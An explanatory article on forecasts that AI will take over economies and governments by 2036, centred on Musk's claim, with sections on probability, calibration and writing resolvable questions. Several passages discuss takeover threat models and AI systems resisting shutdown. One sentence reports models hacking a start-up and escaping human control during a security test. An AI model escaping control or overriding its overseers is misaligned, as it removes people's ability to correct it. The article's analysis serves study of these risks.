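# Predictions that AI will take over economic and political systems within a decade, and how forecasters assess them

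## What an AI takeover of a social system would mean, and what a forecast is

An AI takeover of a social system, such as an economy or a government, would mean that the system's work, decisions or ultimate direction shifted from people to artificial intelligence. Company leaders, researchers and professional forecasters have predicted versions of this for various dates. They disagree about how likely it is, how soon it could happen and sometimes what the phrase means. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, predicted it within ten years. When an interviewer from The Economist asked if he was sure that humans would no longer be in control by then, he answered, "I think it is unlikely" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). The context makes clear that he meant human control was unlikely, because he went on to say how hard it is to imagine chimpanzees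 being in charge.

That spring the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

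Musk and the LEAP panel were answering different questions, so 2036 and 2050 are not dates for the same event. LEAP defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition doesn't cover who controls the system. Ministers and company boards could still tell it what to do. Humans could also lose control of something important to an AI that falls well short of the definition.

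The year 2050 is easy to misread for another reason. It comes from a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so the plain chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. (The multiplication is rough, since the two medians need not come from the same people.)

### Delegation, decision authority and loss of human control

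"Takeover" covers at least three claims, and people often argue for one and then conclude another. Delegation means AI does most of the work in a system while humans set the aims and can take the work back. Decision authority means AI makes binding decisions in the system, either by law or because everyone follows its output in practice. Loss of human control means humans can no longer correct or reverse what AI does in the system.

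At a bank that lends to small firms, delegation would mean that AI reads the accounts, checks the collateral, estimates the chance of default and writes the offer. A credit committee still decides how much risk the bank will run, a loan officer signs each loan, and the bank can give the work back to its staff if the results disappoint. AI gains decision authority when no officer has to sign, so that the model's approval releases the money and its refusal ends the application. It can also gain that authority while an officer still signs, if the officer approves four hundred files a day and has not opened one in months. In either case, the board could still replace the model. Under loss of control it could not, perhaps because nobody at the bank, at another lender or at a contractor still knows how to judge a loan, or because the system gets around the limits engineers place on it and continues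 lending as before when the board orders a change.

A tax office delegates work to AI when the AI matches returns against employers' records and drafts assessments for officials to issue. If the legislature makes an assessment binding as soon as the system issues it, the AI has decision authority, even though the taxpayer may appeal to a human tribunal and the legislature may repeal the rule. Humans have lost control when the appeal and the repeal stop working. For example, the system could collect the money even after the tribunal cancels an assessment, or the ministry could decide to return to human assessors but have no staff to do the work, no records people could read, and no way to rebuild either.

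People can delegate nearly all of a task to machines without losing control of it. Control depends on whether people can notice an error, have the legal power and the technical means to stop the process, and have something to put in its place. For example, computers calculate practically all the interest that banks pay, and clerks could not do it by hand at that scale, yet a bank can change its rate overnight and refund the customers it overcharged. Conversely, a bank might be unable to correct a system that does only a tiny share of its work, such as one that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud, even if people did nearly everything else.

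Still, heavy delegation plausibly raises the chance of losing control later, because an office that replaces its assessors with AI will, after some years, lack the skill to check the AI's work. How much it raises that chance is a factual question that needs its own probability. Musk made both kinds of claim in a single sitting. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he expects AI and robots eventually to handle most digital and physical jobs, which is delegation if humans keep the means to take the jobs back. He also contends that AI will eventually control almost everything, a much larger claim that does not follow from the one about jobs.

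### What a probability forecast commits someone to

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the forecaster believes a described event will happen by a given date. Words are less precise. One reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. The wording can also change within an article. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) uses "won't" in its headline but "may" in its first sentence. Someone could sensibly give the claim a 30% probability, which is consistent with the first sentence but not with the headline.

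The date matters as much as the number. If an event has the same probability *f* in every year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year compounds to 63.4% over a century, an example used in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. People who don't know the formula tend to add the yearly figures, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%. By the same arithmetic, a 20% risk over a ten-year forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date by which somebody can check it) is about 2.2% a year. The yearly risk from AI probably isn't constant, since the systems keep changing, and a forecaster may well place most of the ten-year risk in the last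 few years. But a person who gives 20% for the decade and 10% for each year has made an error, because ten years at 10% come to 65%.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for which observation settles the question and when, so that somebody can declare on the closing date whether the event happened. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", under which a person who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without first asking what it means. In their work on the spread of nuclear weapons, they asked whether a country would officially declare that it possessed them, backed by evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. Questions that anyone can settle are usually narrower than what people wanted to know, and this one leaves out a state that builds a bomb and keeps quiet about it, as most analysts believe Israel has done.

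"Humans will not be in control" fails the clairvoyance test badly, because a clairvoyant would have to ask which humans, in control of what, and whether one country with an AI finance ministry would count. The LEAP question does better, although it is resolved in an unusual way, by counting whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once the outcome is in, anyone can compare it with the forecast. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

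Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% earns a score of 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

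Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events she gives 70% should happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten 50% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25, but his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the five that didn't is slightly miscalibrated, since all of her 90% events happened, but she has a better average Brier score of 0.01.

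Neither measure is very informative about a forecaster when applied to a single event, which is a problem for predictions of AI takeover. If humans are plainly still in control of their governments and economies in 2036, a person who gave loss of control a 10% chance would score 0.01, and a person who gave it a 1% chance would score 0.0001. The scores barely differ, though the two forecasts might have justified very different precautions. Judging which person to trust requires their records on many other questions.

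### Who makes forecasts

Most people who forecast AI's effects earned their audience by doing something other than forecasting. Company leaders, for example, earned theirs by building or running companies. They see unreleased systems and internal data that outsiders do not, which gives them a real advantage in judging AI's capabilities, but they also have products to sell. The Economist observed that Musk's decision to be optimistic about AI suits his own interests, since his companies are developing both AI for mental work and humanoid robots.

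AI researchers qualify as experts through technical work, so they know a good deal about what models can do but not necessarily much about how a bank or a parliament changes its procedures. Economists study growth, employment and the spread of earlier technologies, but many of them don't follow AI engineering closely.

Surveys often pool these groups under the word "expert". The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP because little earlier work had systematically mapped the range of views among experts and the public, according to its full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the survey round behind LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part: 97 research staff at policy think tanks (about a third), 63 computer scientists (fewer than one in four), 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Tetlock and colleagues used a cruder rule in their long-range study, counting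 people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Neither approach selects people for accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues also suspected that specialists have a career incentive to see high risk in the subject they study, because the risk makes their specialty matter.

Superforecasters are the exception, because researchers select them for a strong record on forecasting questions. Fifty-eight of them answered the same LEAP round. But they earned that record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Skill at judging whether a ceasefire will hold until June may or may not carry over to predicting how AI will affect tax administration by 2036.

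Participants on prediction platforms select themselves. Metaculus users post probabilities and build a reputation by being accurate, while traders on markets such as Polymarket stake money. Both systems reward people for being right, but the incentive is weaker when the answer is a decade away. A trader who locks up money until 2036 wants a return for the wait, which can distort the price.

AI systems have recently begun to make forecasts too. Researchers ask language models forecasting questions and record the probabilities they give. They can do this for thousands of questions at little cost, which makes a model's calibration much easier to check than that of an economist who has time to answer only a few. But developers train these models for general ability, on text that includes many human forecasts. When a model's probability agrees with the experts', the agreement may reflect those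 forecasts more than an independent judgment.

### What AI can do in late 2026

All of these forecasters start from an assessment of current AI, which goes out of date within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this measure for software work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence and found that models were becoming both better and harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

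The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including two of the strongest available to the public, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

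## What public figures predict for the next ten years

Musk's claim that humans will probably not be in control by 2036 is unusual, because most of the other well-known predictions concern jobs or economic growth. Someone could believe all of those and still expect parliaments and company boards to stay in charge. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote several of the boldest and argue against them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* *2025 in AI predictions*, by the blogger Jessica Taylor, collects dozens of claims from that year, including predictions of both fast and slow progress. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made his best-known forecast about jobs in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) covered a forecast of US output that his co-founder Jack Clark presented at the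 annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Speaker and date | Prediction | System | Sense of takeover | Deadline | Stated probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2026 | Humans still in control in ten years: "I think it is unlikely" | Society as a whole | Loss of human control | 2036 | None | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Labour market | Delegation | 2026 to 2030 | None | Axios |
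| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | AI could push growth to 10–15% a year | Economy | None stated | None | None | Moll and Imas |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher, 2024 | Growth could reach "30%/year and beyond" | Economy | None stated | "The decade ahead" | None | Moll and Imas |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher, 2026 | People should be "pricing in economic doublings" | Economy | None stated | The 2030s | None | Moll and Imas |
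| Jack Clark, October 2026 | US output could reach $44 trillion | Economy | None stated | 2030 | None | Reuters |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists, 2025 | Transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" | Economy and society | None stated | Decades | None | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Andrew Ng, AI researcher, 2025 | AI that can do any human intellectual task is "still decades away or longer" | None (capability only) | None stated | Decades | None | *2025 in AI predictions* |
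| Ege Erdil, AI forecaster, 2025 | Full automation of remote work is "plausible" | Remote work | Delegation | 2035 | About 30% | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Ben Moll and Alex Imas, September 2026 | Growth above 10% a year is "extremely unlikely" | Economy | None stated | 2036 to 2041 | None | Moll and Imas |

Only Erdil gave a number. The others used words such as "could" and "unlikely", and "could" commits a speaker to very little. Guive Assadi, whom Taylor also quotes, put the chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% for any six months in the next five years at under 30%. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's statement to Axios that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%, although the two sound opposed, because someone who gave that outcome a 25% chance could agree with both.

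### Forecasts of growth and job losses

People who predict fast growth disagree widely about how fast it will be. Over ten years, Amodei's 10 to 15% a year would make the economy 2.6 to 4 times as large, and Aschenbrenner's 30% would make it nearly 14 times as large. The economists Moll and Imas read Douglas's doublings as growth of 100% a year, which would make it 1,024 times as large. His wording also allows a much slower rate, since two doublings spread over the 2030s would take only about 15% a year. Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5% a year, which they call massive by historical standards and which would make the economy about 1.5 or 1.6 times as large. If they have read Douglas correctly, Amodei's forecast is much closer to theirs than to that of Douglas, who works for him.

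Clark's $44 trillion comes from the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for US output in 2030. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the figures in 2025 prices. Output would be $33.5 trillion without any extra push from AI, $34.1 trillion in the "modest" scenario, $36.3 trillion in the "substantial" one and $44.4 trillion in the "extreme" one. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over complex scientific research and improves itself, and annual growth reaches 15.4% by about 2030. Clark admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

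In the same lecture, Clark said that the singularity had begun. The text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), uses the word to mean a period in which AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. That is a claim about the pace of research, and humans could still decide what to do with the results. Clark also asked governments for "unusual and serious rules", which suggests he didn't expect them to lose power by 2030.

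Amodei has changed his wording about jobs several times. In 2025 he spoke of AI wiping out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of them over the same period. This is a weaker claim, because a worker can keep a disrupted job. By May, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026), he was arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

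In his essay, Amodei thinks AI more capable than everyone may arrive within one or two years, while the disruption of jobs could take up to five, so he evidently expects a delay. Weekly Digest's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) quotes a passage in which he describes an economy that is growing at 10 to 20% a year and that AI "is rapidly taking over". The wording is close to Musk's, but the passage goes on to describe individuals who each hold a sizable share of GDP, which would make some humans extremely powerful.

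Other predictions that people cite as forecasts of takeover are only about capability, and could come true without AI having authority over any public decision. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected systems that could act for unlimited periods by the end of 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* records both forecasts.

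### Forecasts of slower change

The sceptics doubt different things. Ng doubts that AI will match human abilities soon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that economies and societies could take decades to change even if the machines improve quickly. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, questioned whether large language models will stay at the leading edge of AI. His doubt is about one method, and a better one might bring the large effects sooner.

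Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, averaged out his views on AGI in 2025 and said "it just feels like a decade to me". That puts it at about 2035, inside Musk's ten years, although Karpathy often appears on lists of sceptics because he called the remaining problems difficult. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made predictions for much nearer dates, such as that household humanoid robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". That prediction can count against people who expected robots in homes by now, but it has little bearing on 2036.

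Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, are harder to classify, because either could accurately be quoted as a sceptic or an enthusiast. One segment of their 2025 appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", and a later segment is about explosive economic growth. Besiroglu also bet that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal.

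Most of these statements come from 2025, and some speakers may have changed their views since. Clark told the IMF that in 2026 AI systems supplied core insights behind solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Forecasts that assumed AI was bad at hard reasoning therefore need revising. Arguments that adoption will be slow are less affected. In September 2026, Moll and Imas described themselves as "extremely bullish" on AI and said that the explosion in capabilities was already happening. They still thought double-digit growth very unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because it requires nearly the whole economy to automate quickly, among several other conditions.

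Moll and Imas have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than the essay's prediction that growth won't reach double digits. If growth reached 12% in 2032, they could win the bet even though that prediction was wrong.

### Musk's argument that humans will lose control

Musk had already said in July 2025 that the idea of humans once managing an economy would come to seem quaint (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That claim was about who would make economic decisions, and he gave no date for it. In November 2025 he said work would become optional and money irrelevant in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). Eight months later he gave ten years for money, dropping the later half of the range. The investor Vinod Khosla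 appeared to agree with him about money but added a warning (Fortune, 2026).

In the July 2026 interview he offered a short argument for the claim about control:

1. AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.
2. When one kind of mind is vastly more intelligent than another, the more intelligent kind is in charge, as humans are over chimpanzees.
3. So humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years.

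Nobody has defined the sum of human intelligence. Test scores rank people but can't be added together, since two people who each score 100 are not equivalent to one who scores 200. A forecaster could instead add up something measurable, such as the hours of mental work that people do in a year, and ask when AI will do more than that. But AI might pass that mark by doing enormous amounts of routine work while remaining poor at the judgments that matter for running a country.

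The best evidence for the five-year date is the speed of recent progress. At the pace Faisal reported, the length of task that models can finish would double almost 17 times in five years, from a working week to about 2,000 years. There is little reason to trust the trend that far out, and it covers only certain kinds of work. Still, a third of those doublings would bring models to tasks of nearly a year, which would be a very large change. It seems reasonable to take the direction of Musk's premise seriously without accepting his threshold or his date. He has at least been fairly consistent about the date. In January 2026 he expected AI to surpass all humans combined by 2030, Fortune reported.

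The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker because people build AI models and, at least today, can run a thousand tests on them before release, retrain them if they misbehave or cut off their electricity. Intelligence is surely part of the reason humans dominate chimpanzees, but chimpanzees did not build humans and have no such control over them. The most intelligent person in an institution also doesn't usually run it. A finance minister with no training in economics can overrule a department full of economists, because the law gives her the authority and she can replace them.

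A defender of Musk can answer that the minister and her economists are nearly equals. She can follow most of their advice, and when she can't, she can ask another economist. If the gap were as wide as Musk describes, she could not judge an AI's advice, and she might have no more reason to trust a second AI than the first. Testing has its own problems. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test.

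A defender of Musk's argument can also drop the comparison to chimpanzees. AI wouldn't need to seize power if people kept handing it over. A bank that insists on human loan officers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a ministry may face similar pressure from faster ministries abroad. If both give the work to AI, after some years they may no longer have the staff to take it back. This is probably the most plausible version of the argument. It relies on competition and lost skills, so it could work even if AI never exceeded the sum of human intelligence. This would also take longer, because institutions would first have to change their procedures and lose their expertise.

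Musk told The Economist that it would be presumptuous to think people could control a far superior intelligence, and that the main task is therefore to give it values that take account of human interests, according to InternetUA's *Люди більше не контролюватимуть суперінтелект* (2026). His argument leaves out what the AI would want, and an AI with such values might choose to obey. For example, an AI tax system might be able to ignore the tribunal above it but still refund the money every time the tribunal cancels an assessment. People could then reverse what the system does, so they would have control for as long as the refunds arrived. Musk would presumably say that they lack control, since the AI could stop at any time. He and more hopeful people may disagree partly about whether to count this as control.

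The timing is demanding too. For the argument to deliver its conclusion by 2036, AI has to pass the threshold by about 2031, a gap of that size has to lead to loss of control, and this has to happen within the five years that remain. If "unlikely" means that continued human control has less than a 50% chance, and this argument is the only route to losing it, the three probabilities must multiply to more than 50%. Three equal probabilities would each have to be at least 79%. Someone who gave each step 60%, which is hardly dismissive, would end up at about 22%. (Other routes to losing control would raise the total.)

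Some of Musk's proposals are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He wants governments to issue people cheques once jobs disappear, and The Economist reports that he wants rival laboratories to inspect each other's models for a week or two before release. Both proposals depend on human decisions still mattering, although he may have only the next few years in mind. He does not equate losing control with disaster. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he said only that the risk was "not zero", and he called abundance the most likely outcome.

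### Why public statements may differ from private estimates

The obvious reason to be suspicious of these predictions is that the people making them have money at stake. Clark gave his lecture while Anthropic was preparing for a possible share listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). But listeners can't tell from a speaker's commercial interest whether he is overstating or understating what AI will do. Amodei and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, both profit if customers believe AI is powerful. Yet Amodei has warned about job losses while Huang has been more optimistic, as Fortune (2025) noted in its report on their public dispute. Amodei has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he told Axios was "obviously" not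 in his economic interest.

Leaders' spending decisions may be more informative than their public predictions. In February 2026 Amodei explained why Anthropic planned its spending on data centres more cautiously than its largest rivals. He was confident that the technical milestone was close, but said that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). His caution suggests that he is less certain about when customers will pay for AI than about what AI will be able to do. It doesn't prove that he privately expects slower progress, because a person who is 80% sure of a boom should still avoid a bet that would bankrupt him the other 20% of the time.

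Company leaders also have inside knowledge, but it doesn't all support the same prediction. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, studied US labour statistics and how customers use the company's models, and found no significant effect of AI on the labour market as of July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no occupation in the US government's classification for which Anthropic's model, Claude, handles every task. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI than among others, although hiring of young workers in those jobs had weakened. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Large job losses could still occur by 2030, so he hasn't refuted Amodei, but the two men give the public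 very different impressions even though they work at the same company.

Moll and Imas suspect that people inside AI companies extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. This seems to me a real risk, even for a completely sincere forecaster.

 A programmer who has watched AI take over most of the coding around her may expect hospitals and town halls to change as fast.

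Some people make predictions as warnings. Amodei told Axios that AI producers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that he hoped to jolt governments and other companies into preparing. If an outcome is bad enough, it makes sense to warn loudly about even a 20% chance of it, but the audience may think the speaker expects it to happen. A warning can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If governments respond to Amodei by slowing the replacement of junior staff, the jobs may survive because he predicted their loss. Clark acknowledges a similar difficulty when he calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it.

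Journalists then shorten these predictions and leave parts out. Amodei's 2025 forecast covered half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, but Fortune (2026) reported it in January as half of all white-collar jobs, a much larger number of people. Reuters reported Clark's $44 trillion figure without the three lower figures from the same model. The New York Times ran its interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). But *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave 2028 as a rough median just for AI that outperforms the best programmers. Elsewhere in 2025, he said he expected strong AGI in the next five to ten years.

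Collections of predictions have a similar bias, because people who expect 2030 to look much like 2026 have less reason to post about it. Taylor calls hers a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive.

### Fame and accuracy

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which predates the current argument about AI, Tetlock linked fame to poor forecasting. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics, and found that the better-known experts tended to be more overconfident. He attributed this partly to how experts think. Those who fitted everything into one big theory forecast worse than those who drew on many partial ones, but they made better media guests because they gave confident answers with few qualifications.

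Tetlock's finding applies only loosely to Musk or Amodei, because he studied commentators on world affairs, and these two became famous by building companies whose products they now forecast. His result is also an average, so it doesn't show which famous people are wrong or that fame caused the errors. Television producers may have preferred people who were already overconfident. At most, the finding is a reason to adjust a celebrity's stated confidence partway towards what less prominent forecasters think. That applies to a famous sceptic's "decades away" as much as to Musk's "unlikely".

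## Turning a broad prediction into a question that can be settled

Musk called human control in ten years "unlikely" but gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his prediction. Even if he had given a probability, two honest people could disagree in 2036 about whether humans were still in control. To write a question that both would answer the same way, someone has to choose a system, a definition of takeover, a measurable sign, a threshold, a date, a source and a rule for disputes. Nearly every choice makes the question cover less of what Musk meant.

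Musk was talking about society as a whole, which nobody can observe all at once, so the question needs a smaller system, such as one country's economy or its tax office. It also has to specify delegation, decision authority or loss of human control, since the evidence for each is different. The answer should depend on something people can count or look up. If nobody publishes the figure, the person writing the question may have to calculate it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide, which no official body reports. The researchers divided about 36,000 daily rides by the driverless-taxi company Waymo by an estimated total of 13.6 million, and gave forecasters the result, about 0.27%, as the starting point.

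Using "by" or "in" before a date can change the answer to a question. If an AI took over a ministry in 2031 and officials removed it a year later, that would count under "by 2036" but not under "in 2036."

The source used to settle a question may change or disappear before the deadline. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, LEAP relies on results from Epoch AI, which runs the test. If Epoch stops reporting them, at least three outside experts help settle the answer. The question also has rules for what happens if the problems change or if models have trained on them. Sources also revise their figures. LEAP panelists forecasting the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI saw a current figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who expected the share to quadruple would have forecast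 8% from the first figure and about 16% from the second.

A strict source can also delay the right answer. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems that includes the Navier–Stokes problem Clark mentioned to the IMF. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have been made without AI. If the institute did not report a solution until 2028, the answer for LEAP's 2027 deadline would be "no", even if the solution was correct.

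Writing and settling these questions is slow, and people have tried to automate it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to do both. It reports that earlier attempts relied on data that arrive regularly, such as weather and stock prices, which limited the variety and usefulness of the questions. Human authors are also tempted to ask about things that are already measured, but nobody publishes a regular measure of human control.

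### The clairvoyance test

Question writers can use the clairvoyance test to find gaps in a draft, because anything the clairvoyant would still have to ask is missing from the wording. Given the draft "Will a government fail to shut down an AI system by 2036?", she would have to ask whether a city council counts as a government, how long the system has to keep running, and what to answer if officials switch off one copy while another runs abroad. If she foresaw a ministry order a shutdown, discover that pensions would stop, and withdraw the order, she couldn't tell from the draft whether to count that as a failure or a change of mind. Each gap needs a clause, so the final question may be a page long.

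A question can pass the test and still be impossible to settle if the answer depends on secret information. The clairvoyant might easily answer "Will any intelligence agency lose control of an AI system for more than a day?", but the people settling the question might never find out, since the agency would have every reason to keep quiet. Tetlock and colleagues therefore required an official declaration and a verifiable explosion in their question about nuclear weapons.

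Forecasters can also misread a question that seemed clear to its writers. LEAP asked what share of school lesson time American pupils would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Despite extensive vetting, forecasters read the question in opposing ways, so *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* leaves the answers out of its analysis.

### Three questions about human control in 2036

Here is one attempt to turn "humans will not be in control in 2036" into questions, with one for each sense of takeover.

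| Choice | Delegation | Decision authority | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The US economy | National governments of G20 countries | Any AI system that a G20 government tries to stop |
| Measurable sign | AI does work tasks with no human review, in a fixed sample of tasks that people did for pay in 2026 | A law lets a machine-learning system set a tax rate, a public budget or a prison sentence without human approval | The government orders a shutdown, tries to carry it out, and the system keeps running |
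| Threshold | More than half of the sample, weighted by hours | One such law in force | 30 days after the order |
| Date | During 2036 | On 31 December 2036 | At any time from 2027 to 2036 |
| Source | A survey of employers | The country's official record of laws | A public statement by the government |
| Disputes | Majority of five labour statisticians | Majority of five lawyers from other countries | Majority of five computer security specialists |

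The delegation question uses a fixed sample of tasks because surveys of working hours could be misleading. The study behind LEAP's work-hours question surveyed people about their own use of AI. If an insurer's AI settles a claim without an employee, that work doesn't appear in anyone's reported hours. The measured share of AI-assisted hours could therefore fall even as AI took over more of the work. A fixed sample avoids this problem, but it misses kinds of work that didn't exist in 2026, and surveying it would require funding.

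The question could resolve "yes" because AI does 60% of the work in the sample, mostly invoices, scheduling and routine code, while managers still set the aims and can give the work back to people. That would be an enormous economic change, but humans would still be in control. The question could also resolve "no" even though humans had lost control of something important. This would happen if AI did only 15% of the work, but that share included nearly all lending and people could no longer correct it.

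For decision authority, the table specifies machine learning because some tax offices already issue routine assessments by computer, following rules that people wrote. Without that restriction and the accompanying list of decisions, the question might resolve "yes" on the day it opened. Even with both, one small law would be enough for a "yes". For example, a parliament could let a model set the rate of a minor tax within a narrow band, and repeal the law whenever it liked. The question also misses authority that AI holds only in practice. If officials sign whatever the AI recommends without reading it, AI could decide most of a government's business and the official record would not show it.

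The shutdown question comes closest to what Musk said, but it has the worst problems. If a government banned a model that anyone can download and thousands of people kept their copies, the model would still be running thirty days later. The answer would then be "yes", but only because people were disobeying the government. A clause could exclude systems that people keep running on purpose, but the five specialists would then have to judge what those people intended. An escape in 2027 like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 wouldn't count unless a government had ordered a shutdown that failed, even though many people would see it as the clearest warning so far.

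The answer could also be "no" because humans had lost control, so the question is least reliable in the situation it is supposed to detect. A government that needs an AI system to pay pensions and run hospitals may never dare to order it shut down, so there would be no failed attempt to record. In the most extreme case, there might be no independent government left to make the public statement.

None of these questions is a good substitute for Musk's claim, so a forecaster's probability for any one of them isn't her probability that he is right. Together they would be more useful, since a world in which all three resolve "yes" would look much more like the one he described than a world in which only the first does.

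### Definitions, scales and votes

Some outcomes are too broad to measure with a single statistic. One response is to write a strict definition, as LEAP did for AGI. Its definition compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Applying it literally would require testing AI on the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, and falling short in just one would make the answer "no". Nobody plans to run those tests. Instead, the panelists will vote on whether AI has met the definition.

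A footnote in the same Forecasting Research Institute post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet because the system must beat the best person, not just the 90th percentile, but easier because it sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation. An AI that outperformed the best people at nearly everything but cost fifty times as much would meet the footnote's description of AGI but not the main text's.

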